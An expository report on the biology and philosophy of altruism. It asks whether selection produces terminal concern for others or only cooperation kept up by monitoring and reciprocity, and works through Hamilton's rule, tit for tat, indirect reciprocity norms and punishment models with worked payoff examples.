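# Does Selection Produce Terminal Concern for Others, or Only Cooperation That Depends on Being Watched and Repaid?

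## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many kinds of organisms help one another at a cost to themselves, which biologists have long found hard to explain. Natural selection makes inherited traits more common over the generations if they help their bearers reproduce, so a trait that costs its bearer offspring while giving offspring to others should die out. Since the 1960s biologists have worked out several conditions under which it doesn't. Philosophers have an older dispute, which *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (Doris, Stich and colleagues 2025, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) traces back to Plato, about whether people ever help others for the others' sake or always for some private advantage. Together, the two inquiries raise the question of what an agent wants when selection has made it cooperative.

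Suppose two agents share food with a partner every day, one because it cares about the partner's welfare and the other only because it expects retaliation if it keeps the food to itself. An observer who records only their behaviour cannot tell them apart as long as the partner can see what they do and retaliate. A London Review of Books review of *Unto Others* (1998), a book by the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson, gives the example of a lobbyist who tries to please a politician only to get favourable treatment. The reviewer's test is to remove the link between the politician's contentment and the favours and see whether any wish to please remains, which in the lobbyist's case it would not.

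This raises the questions of whether selection produces the caring agent or the fearful one, and what each does once it is too strong for its partners to punish. Answering one doesn't settle the other. A fearful agent might keep sharing out of habit after the danger has passed, and a caring agent might care about very few others or care more about something else.

### Two kinds of altruism

Fitness, in biology, is the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. An organism behaves altruistically in the evolutionary sense when its behaviour lowers its own fitness and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, whose alarm calls warn the group of a predator but draw attention to the caller. Sterile worker ants, bees, wasps and termites have a personal fitness of zero, the lowest possible, because they leave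 no offspring. They spend their lives feeding and defending the queen's young.

West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, classify social behaviour by its effects on the actor and the recipient over a whole lifetime. Behaviour that harms the actor and benefits the recipient is altruism, and behaviour that benefits both is mutual benefit. Selfishness benefits the actor and harms the recipient, and spite harms both. A favour that is later repaid with something worth more to the actor is therefore mutual benefit, even though the biologist Robert Trivers called such exchanges "reciprocal altruism" in 1971, a name still in use. Some apparent sacrifices are not altruism for the same reason. Clavien and Chapuisat (2012), in *Altruism across disciplines*, mention male spiders and mantises that let the female eat them during or just after mating. Where food is scarce and a male has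 little chance of a second mate, he can have more offspring by staying than by escaping.

"Cooperation" is broader than "altruism". West and colleagues apply it to behaviour that benefits another individual and that selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds beetles, but producing it isn't cooperation, because selection didn't favour it for that benefit. Both sharers in the example above cooperate, whatever their motives.

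Psychological altruism depends only on motive. An agent is a psychological altruist if it has at least some desires for the well-being of others that it holds for their own sake, not as a means to something else. Nobody seriously doubts that people want to relieve a friend's pain or save a stranger's life. The controversy, as Stich (2015) points out in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, is over whether they ever want this for its own sake. The standard adopted here is lower than that of Clavien and Chapuisat, who call an action psychologically altruistic only if no self-directed consideration helped to cause it. Few human actions could meet that test with certainty. An agent with one altruistic desire among a hundred selfish ones still differs from the purely fearful agent. Sesardic (1999), in *Altruism*, a review of Sober and Wilson's book, similarly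 points out that people who put themselves first but give others' welfare some weight of its own are counterexamples to the claim that everyone is an egoist.

### Neither kind implies the other

Stich observes that a paramecium or a petunia could be an evolutionary altruist without having a mind. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* comes close to being a real example. Foster (2008) describes in *Altruism* how thousands of its single cells gather into a fruiting body, and many of them die to form a stalk that holds the others up as spores. The cells that die have no concern for the survivors' welfare. The explanation of sterility in worker insects also doesn't depend on what the insects want, and Clavien and Chapuisat remark that the theory accounts for worker bees whatever the bees may be thinking.

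A mother who wants her child to do well for the child's sake is a psychological altruist. Her care is not evolutionary altruism, though, because a child that thrives is part of her own reproductive success. A kind act may also have no effect on anyone's fitness, and a purely self-interested one may raise a neighbour's fitness a good deal.

Because of this independence, a trait can spread through a harsh process without being a selfish motive. Many readers have nonetheless taken Darwinism to show that apparent kindness must be self-interest in disguise, and the biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". The independence also means that self-sacrifice in bees doesn't show that people are kind. Sober and Wilson add that calling every behaviour that evolves through kinship "really selfish" leaves the word "altruistic" only for behaviour that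 can't evolve.

*Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* points out an inconsistency in the work of the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, and others who share their approach. They grant that evolutionary explanations of cooperation "remain silent as to the proximate motives" of helpers, but then write as if animals or people who help in exchange for help must be calculating their own advantage. Trivers, who started that theory, had proposed that the working motive was moralistic aggression, or anger at cheats, rather than shrewd calculation. So it would be a mistake to assign the caring agent to one evolutionary process and the fearful agent to another before looking at the evidence.

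However, in work that Doris and colleagues discuss, Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) argue that where a desire came from matters as well as what it is for. They see a "taint" of egoism in an organism's desire for another's welfare if the organism acquired it because having it brought rewards, even if the organism now holds the desire for its own sake. They still call the result altruism, of a "non-classical" sort. For an agent that has escaped its partners' control, the present content of the desire seems more important than its origin, since an agent that wants its partner to do well has a reason to help whether or not anyone still rewards it. The origin would matter a great deal if the desire faded once the rewards stopped, but whether that happens is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

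### Two meanings of "ultimate"

The word "ultimate" can confuse readers of this literature because biologists and philosophers use it differently. In biology, ultimate explanations concern "why a behavior exists" and proximate ones "how it works", as *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* puts it. Philosophers call a desire ultimate when the agent holds it for its own sake. A mother's wish for her child's welfare, held for its own sake, is therefore an ultimate desire to a philosopher and a proximate cause to a biologist. The biologist's ultimate explanation would be that mothers with such wishes left more descendants.

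Stich uses both senses of "ultimate" in a single article, where he asks for the "ultimate" explanation of a trait that he has defined in terms of ultimate desires. He keeps the two senses apart, but a less careful reader may learn that the ultimate cause of parental care is reproductive success and conclude that parents ultimately want reproductive success. Hardly anyone wants that above all else. The word is ambiguous even within biology. Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, objects that it conflates a trait's history with its adaptive function, and recommends dropping it. From here on, this report calls a desire that an agent holds for its own sake a "terminal" desire, and calls the kind of explanation biologists seek an "evolutionary explanation".

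### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Biologists borrowed their standard model of the problem, the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the simplest version, the donation game, each player decides whether to give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player's own payoff is as follows.

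| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives** | 2 | −1 |
| **Player keeps** | 3 | 0 |

In both columns, a player gets 1 more by keeping than by giving, because a keeper gives up nothing and its choice doesn't affect what it receives from the other player. Yet two givers get 2 each, while two keepers get nothing.

In the evolutionary version, nobody has to reason about the payoff table. Payoffs are numbers of offspring, added to a baseline that every organism has. Each organism inherits its type, giver or keeper, and passes it on unchanged. The type with the higher average payoff becomes more common.

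Suppose a third of the population are givers and pairs form at random. A giver then meets another giver a third of the time, so its average payoff is 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. A keeper meets givers just as often but gives up nothing, so it averages 3 × 1/3 = 1. The difference is what a giver loses by giving. It stays the same however common givers are, so they dwindle until none remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on biological altruism uses a prisoner's dilemma with different numbers and also concludes that selection favors selfishness if partners meet at random and only once.

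When players meet repeatedly, they can use strategies such as tit for tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move. Givers can also become more common when players meet only once, if givers tend to meet each other.

### Kin selection and Hamilton's rule

Individuals that share a gene most often meet through family life. The biologist William Hamilton worked out the consequences in 1964 using the coefficient of relatedness, r. This is the probability that two individuals have copies of the same gene, at a given place in the genome, because both inherited it from a shared ancestor. The value of r is 1/2 for full siblings and for parent and child, 1/4 for grandparent and grandchild, and 1/8 for first cousins.

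Giving spreads if everyone in the earlier population, where a third are givers, plays with a full sibling. Half the time, the sibling has the same type by descent. The other half, its type is effectively a random draw from the population. A giver's chance of having a giver for a partner is now 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3, while a keeper's is only 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The giver therefore averages 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1, and the keeper averages 3 × 1/6 = 1/2.

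The general result falls out of the same arithmetic. A giver's chance of meeting a giver exceeds a keeper's by exactly r, so givers receive rb more than keepers on average and pay c more. Giving spreads when

rb > c,

which is Hamilton's rule. With b = 3 and c = 1, relatedness has to exceed 1/3. Siblings pass (1.5 against 1) and cousins fail (0.375 against 1). Foster puts the sibling case in terms of broods: selection can favour helping a sister if the help adds more than two of her offspring for each one the helper gives up.

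Hamilton's rule is so short that people have been suspicious of it for half a century. Birch, in *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton's rule*, says that a lot of people wonder how the mathematics of altruism could be that simple. It is that simple in the donation game, because costs and benefits are just added together. The general proof needs stronger assumptions.

Hamilton also restated the result in terms of an organism's inclusive fitness, which is its own fitness plus its effects on the fitness of all others, each weighted by relatedness. A sterile worker has no fitness of its own but can have high inclusive fitness. Stich defines evolutionary altruism as behaviour that lowers inclusive fitness, so a worker whose sterility evolved through kin selection would not be an altruist. This report instead follows Hamilton and Sober and Wilson, who measured the actor's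 fitness by its own offspring. The devoted mother is not an altruist under either definition.

Kin selection doesn't require an animal to know who its relatives are. If kin live close together, an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help kin. Birds care for the young in their nests, which are nearly always their own, and cuckoos exploit this by laying eggs in other birds' nests. Helping can also evolve without kinship if something else brings givers together, such as a gene that causes both generosity and a liking for a particular feeding ground. Biologists use the term "assortment" for this tendency of like to meet like, and r in its most general form measures it. In practice, most assortment comes from kinship.

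### Group selection

Darwin explained human self-sacrifice differently. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he granted that a man ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but argued that a tribe with many such members would defeat most other tribes. The usual objection, which Richard Dawkins called "subversion from within", is that one selfish mutant in a group of altruists benefits from the others' sacrifices, makes none itself and out-reproduces them. In the 1960s George Williams and John Maynard Smith persuaded most biologists that selection between groups was too weak to offset this advantage.

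Later versions of group selection, including Sober and Wilson's, let groups form, dissolve and mix again. In the donation game, each pair can be treated as a group. In a mixed pair, the keeper gets 3 and the giver gets −1, for a total of 2. Two givers get 4 between them, and two keepers get nothing. Givers do worse than keepers within every mixed group, but they can still become more common in the whole population if enough of them are grouped with other givers. With these payoffs, that requirement is the same as Hamilton's condition, and several theorists have shown that the newer group selection is mathematically equivalent to kin selection in most cases, if not all.

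The remaining argument is about causes. Sober and Wilson maintain that only the group-level description captures why altruism spreads in such cases. The reviewer in the London Review of Books replies that one can model the same events at the level of groups, individuals or genes, and that none of these is the "real" one. West and colleagues prefer kin selection on practical grounds, since its models are easier to build and to apply to particular species. Whoever is right, the answer doesn't bear on motives, because the models include only who meets whom and how many offspring each leaves, and they treat a giver that acts from affection as the same type as one that acts from fear.

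## What makes concern for others terminal

A definition of terminal concern must distinguish between giving from affection and giving from fear, a difference that a biologist's model can leave out. Both food sharers in the opening example want their partner to eat, and both may want it strongly. They differ in how this desire connects with their other desires and beliefs.

### How one desire leads to another

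On the standard philosophical account, people form many of their desires through practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together cause a new desire. In Stich's example, someone wants an espresso and believes the best place to get one is the Starbucks on George Street, so they form a desire to go there. They also believe the best way there is to take the lift down to the street, so they form a desire to take the lift. The chain ends in a desire to do something that needs no more planning, such as pressing a button.

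Desires that practical reasoning produces or sustains are instrumental. Not all desires can be instrumental, because the chain of reasoning behind them would then go back forever or run in a circle. The desires that start these chains are terminal. The fearful sharer wants to avoid a beating, believes that its partner beats anyone who hoards food, and therefore wants the partner to have some. The caring sharer starts with a desire for the partner's welfare and needs beliefs only to work out how to promote it.

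People often want something for more than one reason. A woman may want her brother to be well both because she loves him and because she depends on him to run the family shop. On Stich's wording, her desire is instrumental because practical reasoning helps to sustain it. Garson (2016), in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, calls a desire instrumental only if the agent's sole reason for having it is a belief that satisfying it will serve some other desire. On that wording, her desire is terminal. Garson's version is better here because an agent needs only some terminal concern to count as a psychological altruist, and the sister would still want her brother to be well if the shop closed.

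An instrumental desire can also become terminal. Stich imagines Tom, a teenager who wants to make the US Olympic track team and believes a long, hard run every day will get him there. Tom eventually realises he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day, even though he no longer thinks running is a good means to anything else he wants. Stich expects many such cases, because the mind is unlikely to keep a record of the belief behind each desire and delete the desire once the belief is gone. In the same way, years of feeding a partner out of fear could leave an agent with a terminal desire for the partner to eat.

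### Egoism, hedonism and altruism

Psychological egoism is the claim that all of a person's terminal desires are for their own benefit. Hedonism is the narrower claim that people ultimately want only to feel pleasure and avoid pain. Psychological altruism requires only that some terminal desires be for the good of others, so a single such desire would refute both egoism and hedonism.

Egoists have an answer to most apparent counterexamples. *Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly defending egoism when he broke off to save some piglets from drowning. His companion pointed out the contradiction. Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying about them.

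Lincoln's distress over the pigs may show that he already cared about them, but it doesn't show that he cared for their own sake. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler similarly argued that people get pleasure from things because they already wanted them. Sober and Wilson object that this shows only that the desire came first, which a hedonist can accept. People enjoy a meal because they wanted food, but they may have wanted the food for the sake of the enjoyment. The egoist argument that everyone acts on their own desires, and so always seeks their own satisfaction, also fails. A desire is satisfied, in the sense that applies to every action, when the person gets what they wanted, and they may feel no pleasure when that happens.

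Some desires aren't aimed at anyone's benefit. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party held in a cathedral, and who might provide for it in his will, so he would never see it. If people have terminal desires like this one, egoism is false, but altruism may be false as well. Butler's example was revenge, since a vengeful person wants someone else to suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* acknowledges that it is harder to establish whether anyone wants this for its own sake. An avenger may want relief, or want to deter the next offender.

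Duty is a more important case because it often leads people to help. The psychologist Daniel Batson uses the term "principlism" for motivation whose terminal aim is to uphold a moral principle such as fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the point to any rule people learn from their culture, since they may come to want to comply for its own sake. A person who feeds the neighbours only because the local norm requires it isn't an altruist on the standard account, and would presumably stop if the norm changed. Stich thinks learning a norm can also give people a terminal desire to help in the circumstances it covers, and he counts that desire as altruistic. The two kinds of helper would be hard to tell apart until the norm changed.

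Other desires concern both the agent and someone else. In *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (2011), May imagines Nate, who sees a car overturn and trap a woman called Brenda. Other people are nearby, but Nate wants to be the one who helps her. Milhouse, by contrast, wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care how she feels about it. Sober and Wilson put such desires in a category of their own, but May sorts them by who has to benefit for the agent to get what it wants. Nate's desire is altruistic because he doesn't get what he wants unless Brenda is better off, whereas Milhouse can get everything he wants at Lisa's expense.

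### What a desire is for and what switches it off

Concern for someone's own sake can depend on conditions, though people often assume it can't. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against a similar confusion about value. Whether a thing is good as an end or as a means is a separate question from whether its goodness depends on conditions. Someone who would stop playing the piano if it became a chore may still play for the sake of playing. Philosophers who confuse the two questions conclude that anything whose goodness depends on its being pleasant is only a means to pleasure.

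The same goes for desires. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley treat every desire as having a condition as well as an object, though the condition is trivial for ordinary desires. In an example from *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their work, someone wants an ice cream later if they still feel like it. If the appetite passes, the desire lapses without being frustrated. Concern for another person can lapse in much the same way, whether it is terminal or instrumental.

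| | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal** | A woman wants her friend to do well for the friend's own sake, until the friend betrays her. | A father wants his son to do well for the son's own sake, even after the son has robbed him. |
| **Instrumental** | A trader does favours only for people who are sure to return them. | A shopkeeper gives every customer the right change, because a name for honesty is profitable. |

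The woman probably never thought of her friendship as having a condition. Betrayal may have destroyed the desire, but the effect on her behaviour is the same as if the friendship had been conditional. Her case also differs from that of someone who still wants to help a friend but doesn't because the danger outweighs that concern.

A shopkeeper gives the right change even to a child who can't count. She may do this because working out which customers she could safely cheat is too much trouble, or because getting caught once would cost her more than many small thefts would bring in. In either case, her rule is unconditional only in that it applies to every customer. If she came to believe that honesty was losing her money overall, she would have no reason to keep it. Every instrumental desire depends on a belief that satisfying it serves some further goal, even when the desire supports a rigid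 rule.

Conditional cooperation is poor evidence of selfish motives. An animal that refuses to feed companions that cheat may do so because it expects nothing in return, or it may care about its companions and stop caring about those that cheat. Even an animal that always helps may not care about those it helps.

A desire can be terminal and still depend on its object's usefulness. Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, finds this pattern in Aristotle's remarks on amusement. People need to relax in order to work, so it makes sense for them to choose amusement, but they can then enjoy it as an end. An employer could similarly be fond of an assistant and want her to flourish for her own sake, yet lose interest once she can no longer do the job. So even terminal concern might not last once an agent no longer needs anyone.

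### Whether it matters where a desire came from

The standard account is based on what an agent wants and what now sustains the desire. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, trace the "taint" of egoism mentioned earlier to the mechanism that produced the desire. They call a mechanism egoistic if selection favoured it only for increasing its bearer's own reproduction. Their main example is learning from reward, an old and widespread ability found even in solitary sea slugs. They call a mechanism altruistic if selection favoured it at least partly for increasing the reproduction of others. An inborn tendency to want to soothe a crying baby would qualify. If a desire is a by-product of something else, its source is neutral.

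Piccinini and Schulz call altruists "classical" if their terminal desires for others' welfare came from altruistic or neutral sources, and "non-classical" if those desires came from egoistic sources. Soldiers are their example of non-classical altruism. Training and combat reward soldiers for looking after one another and punish them for failing to, and they come to care about their comrades much as family members care about each other.

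The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a looser version of the scheme, in which even an instrumental desire for another's welfare counts as non-classical altruism. Under that version, the fearful sharer would be an altruist. The 2018 definition requires a terminal desire, so it distinguishes between the two sharers.

Suppose adults praise a girl whenever she shares her lunch with a classmate. She may work out that sharing brings praise and do it for that reason, which makes her an egoist on both Piccinini and Schulz's scheme and the standard account. She may pick up a habit of handing over half her sandwich, with no aim. Or she may come to want her classmate to have enough to eat, which makes her a non-classical altruist. Her history of rewards is the same in each case, so nobody could tell from it alone what she wants. Piccinini and Schulz also point out that reward only strengthens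 a desire that has already occurred. The girl must have wanted, at least once, for her classmate to have enough to eat before praise could reinforce that desire, so its first occurrence needs another explanation.

The main objection to giving a desire's source so much weight is that the source doesn't settle what the desire is for. People may want water only because wanting it helped their ancestors to survive, but, as May points out, what they want is still water. Past rewards don't settle a desire's aim either. Stich describes a girl, Emma, who obeys her community's moral norms because she thinks God will punish her if she doesn't. She later loses that belief but still wants to obey some of the norms. According to Stich, both sides in the old dispute over egoism would call a desire for another's well-being terminal if the person no longer believes that it serves anything else, even if it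 began as a means.

Stich seems to be right about this. The origin of a desire is more useful as a clue to what might destroy it. In a 1964 argument that May summarises, the philosopher Michael Slote drew on the behaviourist theories of learning of the time. According to these theories, people acquire altruistic desires because helping brings basic rewards such as food, and the desires die out if all such rewards stop. Slote concluded that the desires had been instrumental all along. Psychologists have since given up much of behaviourism, but his inference is doubtful even if those theories are right.

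Garson reads such a case differently. On the usual form of hedonism, people want others to do well only because they expect to get pleasure from it. On what Garson calls "reinforcement hedonism", they can want others to do well for the others' own sake, but the desire lasts only as long as it is in fact associated with pleasure, whatever they believe. The pleasure of imagining the desired result is enough to sustain the desire, so someone can keep wanting world peace for a lifetime. A desire that fades for lack of pleasure was still terminal while it lasted, because it did not depend on any reasoning about pleasure.

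Garson admits he can't show that pleasure is the only thing that maintains terminal desires. In drug addiction, for instance, craving can long outlast most of the enjoyment. Piccinini and Schulz expect that a desire to help that others have rewarded will often last long after the encouragement stops. Both views could be right if the girl still enjoys seeing her classmate eat after the adults have stopped praising her. If she enjoyed only the praise, Garson's theory implies that her concern will fade.

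### The removal test

The earlier test for the lobbyist who courts a politician works for any helper. The test is to remove the helper's further aim, as when the lobbyist retires and no longer wants favours, or to let the helper learn that helping no longer serves that aim, as when the politician loses office. Either change removes the basis for an instrumental desire to help, but not for a terminal one.

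The test depends on what the helper believes. A fearful sharer that hasn't noticed that its partner is too weak to retaliate will keep sharing, so we can't infer from its sharing how much it cares. The tester also has to identify every further aim the help might serve. Even if Lincoln had been certain that nobody would ever hear about the piglets, he might have helped them for his own peace of mind. To test this, one would have to offer him a drug that made him forget them and see whether he took it and walked on. Batson's experiments, discussed later, try to exclude the suspected aims one at a time.

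A helper whose concern is terminal but conditional can fail the test. When a man stops visiting a friend who no longer does him favours, he may have wanted only the favours, or he may feel that the friend has let him down. A case where the friend was too ill to do favours would be more informative, because the visits would bring the man nothing and he would have no grounds for resentment. This doesn't work for the employer whose fondness for his assistant depends on her usefulness, since any change that makes her useless also ends the fondness. One would have to look at whether he does more for her than his own interests require while she is still useful.

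An agent without terminal concern may also pass the test. Garson discusses a case from Stich in which a parent wants only pleasure but believes that the child's welfare will bring it, and no evidence can change this belief. Such a parent would keep looking after the child however little pleasure it brought. The desire for the child's welfare is instrumental by definition, but no ordinary form of the test would reveal this, because the parent can't learn that helping has stopped serving the further aim.

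Habitual helping can also look like terminal concern for a while. The psychologists Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, argue that some helping comes from a habitual system that repeats what has been rewarded in the past. A familiar situation triggers the act without the agent working out what it will bring this time, so learning that the reward has gone has no direct effect on the habit. The agent may have to help without reward several times before the habit weakens, and if such occasions are rare, it could last for years. Gęsiarz and Crockett also describe inborn responses that reflect what worked for the agent's ancestors, and a single lifetime without reward would presumably change those even less.

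Even desires can lag behind the facts in this way. Garson describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous some hours later. The rat kept seeking sugar water and lost the desire only when it tasted the drink again and immediately felt sick.

Changing what the partner needs may be a more reliable way to tell a terminal desire from a habit than waiting for the behaviour to stop, since on Garson's theory a terminal desire can fade too. Piccinini and Schulz distinguish desires from automatic responses by whether the agent represents a goal, and an agent with a goal can look for new ways to reach it. If the usual food starts to make the partner ill, an agent that wants the partner to be well has a reason to find other food for it, while one that shares from habit will probably keep giving it the same food.

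## When selection favours reciprocity, reputation and punishment

Hamilton's rule explains help between relatives, but people also feed and defend non-relatives. In the donation game, givers who meet partners at random do worse than players who keep everything, however large the benefit of a gift. Givers can do better if they give mainly to partners who also give. Relatedness can bring this about, and so can information about a partner's past behaviour, which a giver can get from its own dealings with the partner or from others in the group. In groups, givers can also punish those who take without giving.

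### Direct reciprocity

Trivers argued in 1971 that helping can evolve between unrelated individuals if those who receive help tend to return it later, and if helpers notice who doesn't and stop helping them. He called this "reciprocal altruism". In 1981 Hamilton and the political scientist Robert Axelrod restated the argument as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet many times and neither knows which round will be the last. If they knew, neither would help in the last round, because the other couldn't retaliate afterwards. Neither would then have a reason to help in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

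Axelrod also ran two computer tournaments in which programs from other researchers played the game against one another. Tit for tat, which gives first and then copies its partner's last move, was the simplest entry and won.

Tit for tat pays only if relationships last long enough. Let w be the chance, after any round, that the same two players meet again. They then play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, compares tit for tat with a strategy of always keeping. Two tit-for-tat players each gain b − c in every round. A keeper gets b from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing after that. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a rare keeper therefore does worse than the others when

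(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

which simplifies to w > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to exceed 1/3.

| Chance of another round (w) | Average number of rounds | Each of two tit-for-tat players gets | A keeper gets from a tit-for-tat player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 9/10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |

The condition is equivalent to wb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with w in place of r. A giver loses c now and gets b back in the next round with probability w. Trivers's article already contained a similar result, which he credited to Hamilton.

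The condition ensures only that tit for tat can resist keepers once it is common. Where nearly everyone keeps, a lone tit-for-tat player loses 1 at each first meeting and gets nothing back, so a population of keepers is stable too. Tit-for-tat players do better than keepers only once they make up more than half the population if w = 1/2, or more than one in eighteen if w = 9/10. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that tit for tat could get started in a cluster of relatives.

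Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally fails to give, the other retaliates, and they then take turns punishing each other. More forgiving strategies avoid this. A player using "generous tit for tat" always returns a gift and overlooks a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which is two-thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. A player using "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last move if that move turned out well and otherwise switches. Two such players are cooperating again two rounds after an accident. But a win-stay, lose-shift player that accidentally cheats an unconditional giver benefits and keeps cheating.

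Unconditional givers make cooperative populations vulnerable to keepers. Among tit-for-tat players, they do exactly as well as everyone else because nobody keeps, so nobody retaliates. Their numbers can therefore grow by chance until keepers can spread by exploiting them. Nowak notes that populations often cycle between keeping, tit for tat and unconditional giving. An agent that cared about others whatever they did, and gave accordingly, would be open to the same exploitation.

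### Indirect reciprocity

People also help strangers they will probably never meet again. One explanation is that others who see or hear of the good deed become more willing to help the helper. In 1998 Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund modelled this with "image scoring". Each player has a public score that rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and players help only partners whose score is high enough.

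In Nowak's simplified version, givers help everyone except those they know to be keepers. Let q be the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. Two givers always help each other, so each gets b − c. A keeper gets b from a giver only if the giver doesn't know its reputation, which comes to b(1 − q) on average. Givers can resist keepers when

b − c > b(1 − q),

or q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, a giver among givers gets 2. If players know a partner's reputation half the time, a keeper gets 1.5 and dies out. If they know it only a quarter of the time, the keeper gets 2.25 and spreads. The threshold is 1/3 again, and a population of keepers is again stable.

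This calculation assumes that a giver who refuses to help a keeper stays in good standing. But under image scoring, anyone who refuses a cheat loses points, just as the cheat did, and other players may then refuse to help them. A player who wants to keep a high score would do better to help everyone, including cheats, and cheats would then prosper. Later models therefore consider the reputation of the person refused. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection and mutation led to a norm under which refusing a bad person earns a good reputation. The table compares this norm with a version of image scoring in which reputations are either good or bad.

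| What the player did | Reputation under image scoring | Reputation under stern-judging |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a good person | Good | Good |
| Refused a good person | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad person | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad person | Bad | Good |

Under stern-judging, a refusal to help counts as justified if the other person deserved it, whatever the refuser's reasons. So a miser who never wanted to help anyone gets credit for turning away a cheat, and someone who helps a cheat out of pity gets a bad name.

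Stern-judging is one of the norms known as the "leading eight". According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), nearly everyone cooperates when a whole population adopts one of these norms. All eight let a good person refuse to help a bad one without losing standing, though some also allow helping a bad person. They work best when people agree about who is good. If two observers disagree about whether a beggar is good, they will also disagree about whether refusing him was justified or mean. Nowak wrote in 2006 that nobody had yet exactly analysed the realistic case, in which reputations come in degrees and people hold different opinions of the same person.

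### Punishment in groups

Refusing to help is a poor way to punish a free rider in a larger group, because it hurts everyone. Suppose six people can each give up 1 unit to add 3 to a common pot, which all six then share equally. If everyone contributes, each gains 2. If one person doesn't, the pot holds 15 and each share is 2.5. The free rider gains the full 2.5, while the other five gain only 1.5 each. If those five stop contributing in protest, they lose their own gains too.

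A fine hurts only the free rider. In this example, contributing 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor through their share of the pot, so a fine of more than 0.5 makes free riding unprofitable. But suppose one contributor spends 0.3 to fine the free rider 1.5. The free rider then has 1, the punisher has 1.2, and the four contributors who didn't punish have 1.5 each. Theorists call those four second-order free riders. They do better than the punisher, so punishers become rarer over the generations, and once punishers are rare, free riding becomes profitable again.

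The punisher may get the money back if the free rider starts to contribute. Each extra contribution raises everyone's share by 0.5, so one round of it more than covers the 0.3. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson modelled this possibility in 1992, and *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes their results. Punishers do better than non-punishers while punishers are rare, because most non-punishers are then in groups where nobody punishes. As punishers become common, others can benefit from the punishment without doing any themselves. The population settles into a mixture of punishers, contributors who don't punish, and free riders, many of whom contribute under threat.

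Boyd and Richerson then built a model in which punishers also punish people who fail to punish. This solves the second-order problem, but it can sustain a useless or cruel rule as easily as a cooperative one. For example, a custom of burning part of the harvest might cost each member of a group 1 and benefit nobody. If breaking the custom brings a fine of 2, and so does letting a breaker go unpunished, each person does best to burn the grain and fine anyone who doesn't. Some theorists conclude that competition between groups with different customs must explain why so many enforced customs are useful.

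Krasnow and colleagues think that conclusion is premature, partly because they doubt that real people punish non-punishers in this way. In their simulations, agents punish only some of the time, belong to several overlapping groups, and remember who has punished them. Cooperation and punishment then evolve through individual advantage alone, even in fairly large groups. Agents in these simulations can't punish cooperators, however, and letting them do so could change the outcome.

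In this model, an agent that has been punished contributes when anyone who has punished it is present. Otherwise, it falls back on its "default" tendency to cooperate, which evolves separately. A group can therefore get a lot of work out of members who would do little of it unsupervised.

### Strong reciprocity and its critics

In anonymous experiments, people who will meet a stranger only once often share money, return favours and pay to punish players who have treated others badly. Gintis, Bowles and the economist Ernst Fehr call this disposition "strong reciprocity". A strong reciprocator rewards cooperation and punishes cheating even if it will never gain from doing so, while a reciprocal altruist, as biologists use the term, does so only when it serves its long-term interest. Gintis and his colleagues also see strong reciprocity in everyday life, such as in how firms set wages and how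 people pay their taxes.

Gintis proposes that strong reciprocity evolved because it helped groups survive danger. Famine or war may scatter a group, which lowers w, the chance that its members will meet again. Cooperation that relies on future rounds then fails when the group most needs it. A group with enough strong reciprocators would keep cooperating and be more likely to survive. In models by Gintis and his colleagues, a small number of strong reciprocators could invade a self-interested population and persist.

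Critics reply that people in these experiments are acting on instincts that served their ancestors' interests. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, set out this view before arguing against it. On this view, ancestral groups were small, so anyone a person met was likely to turn up again. People lost more by treating a future partner badly than by being nice to someone who never reappeared.

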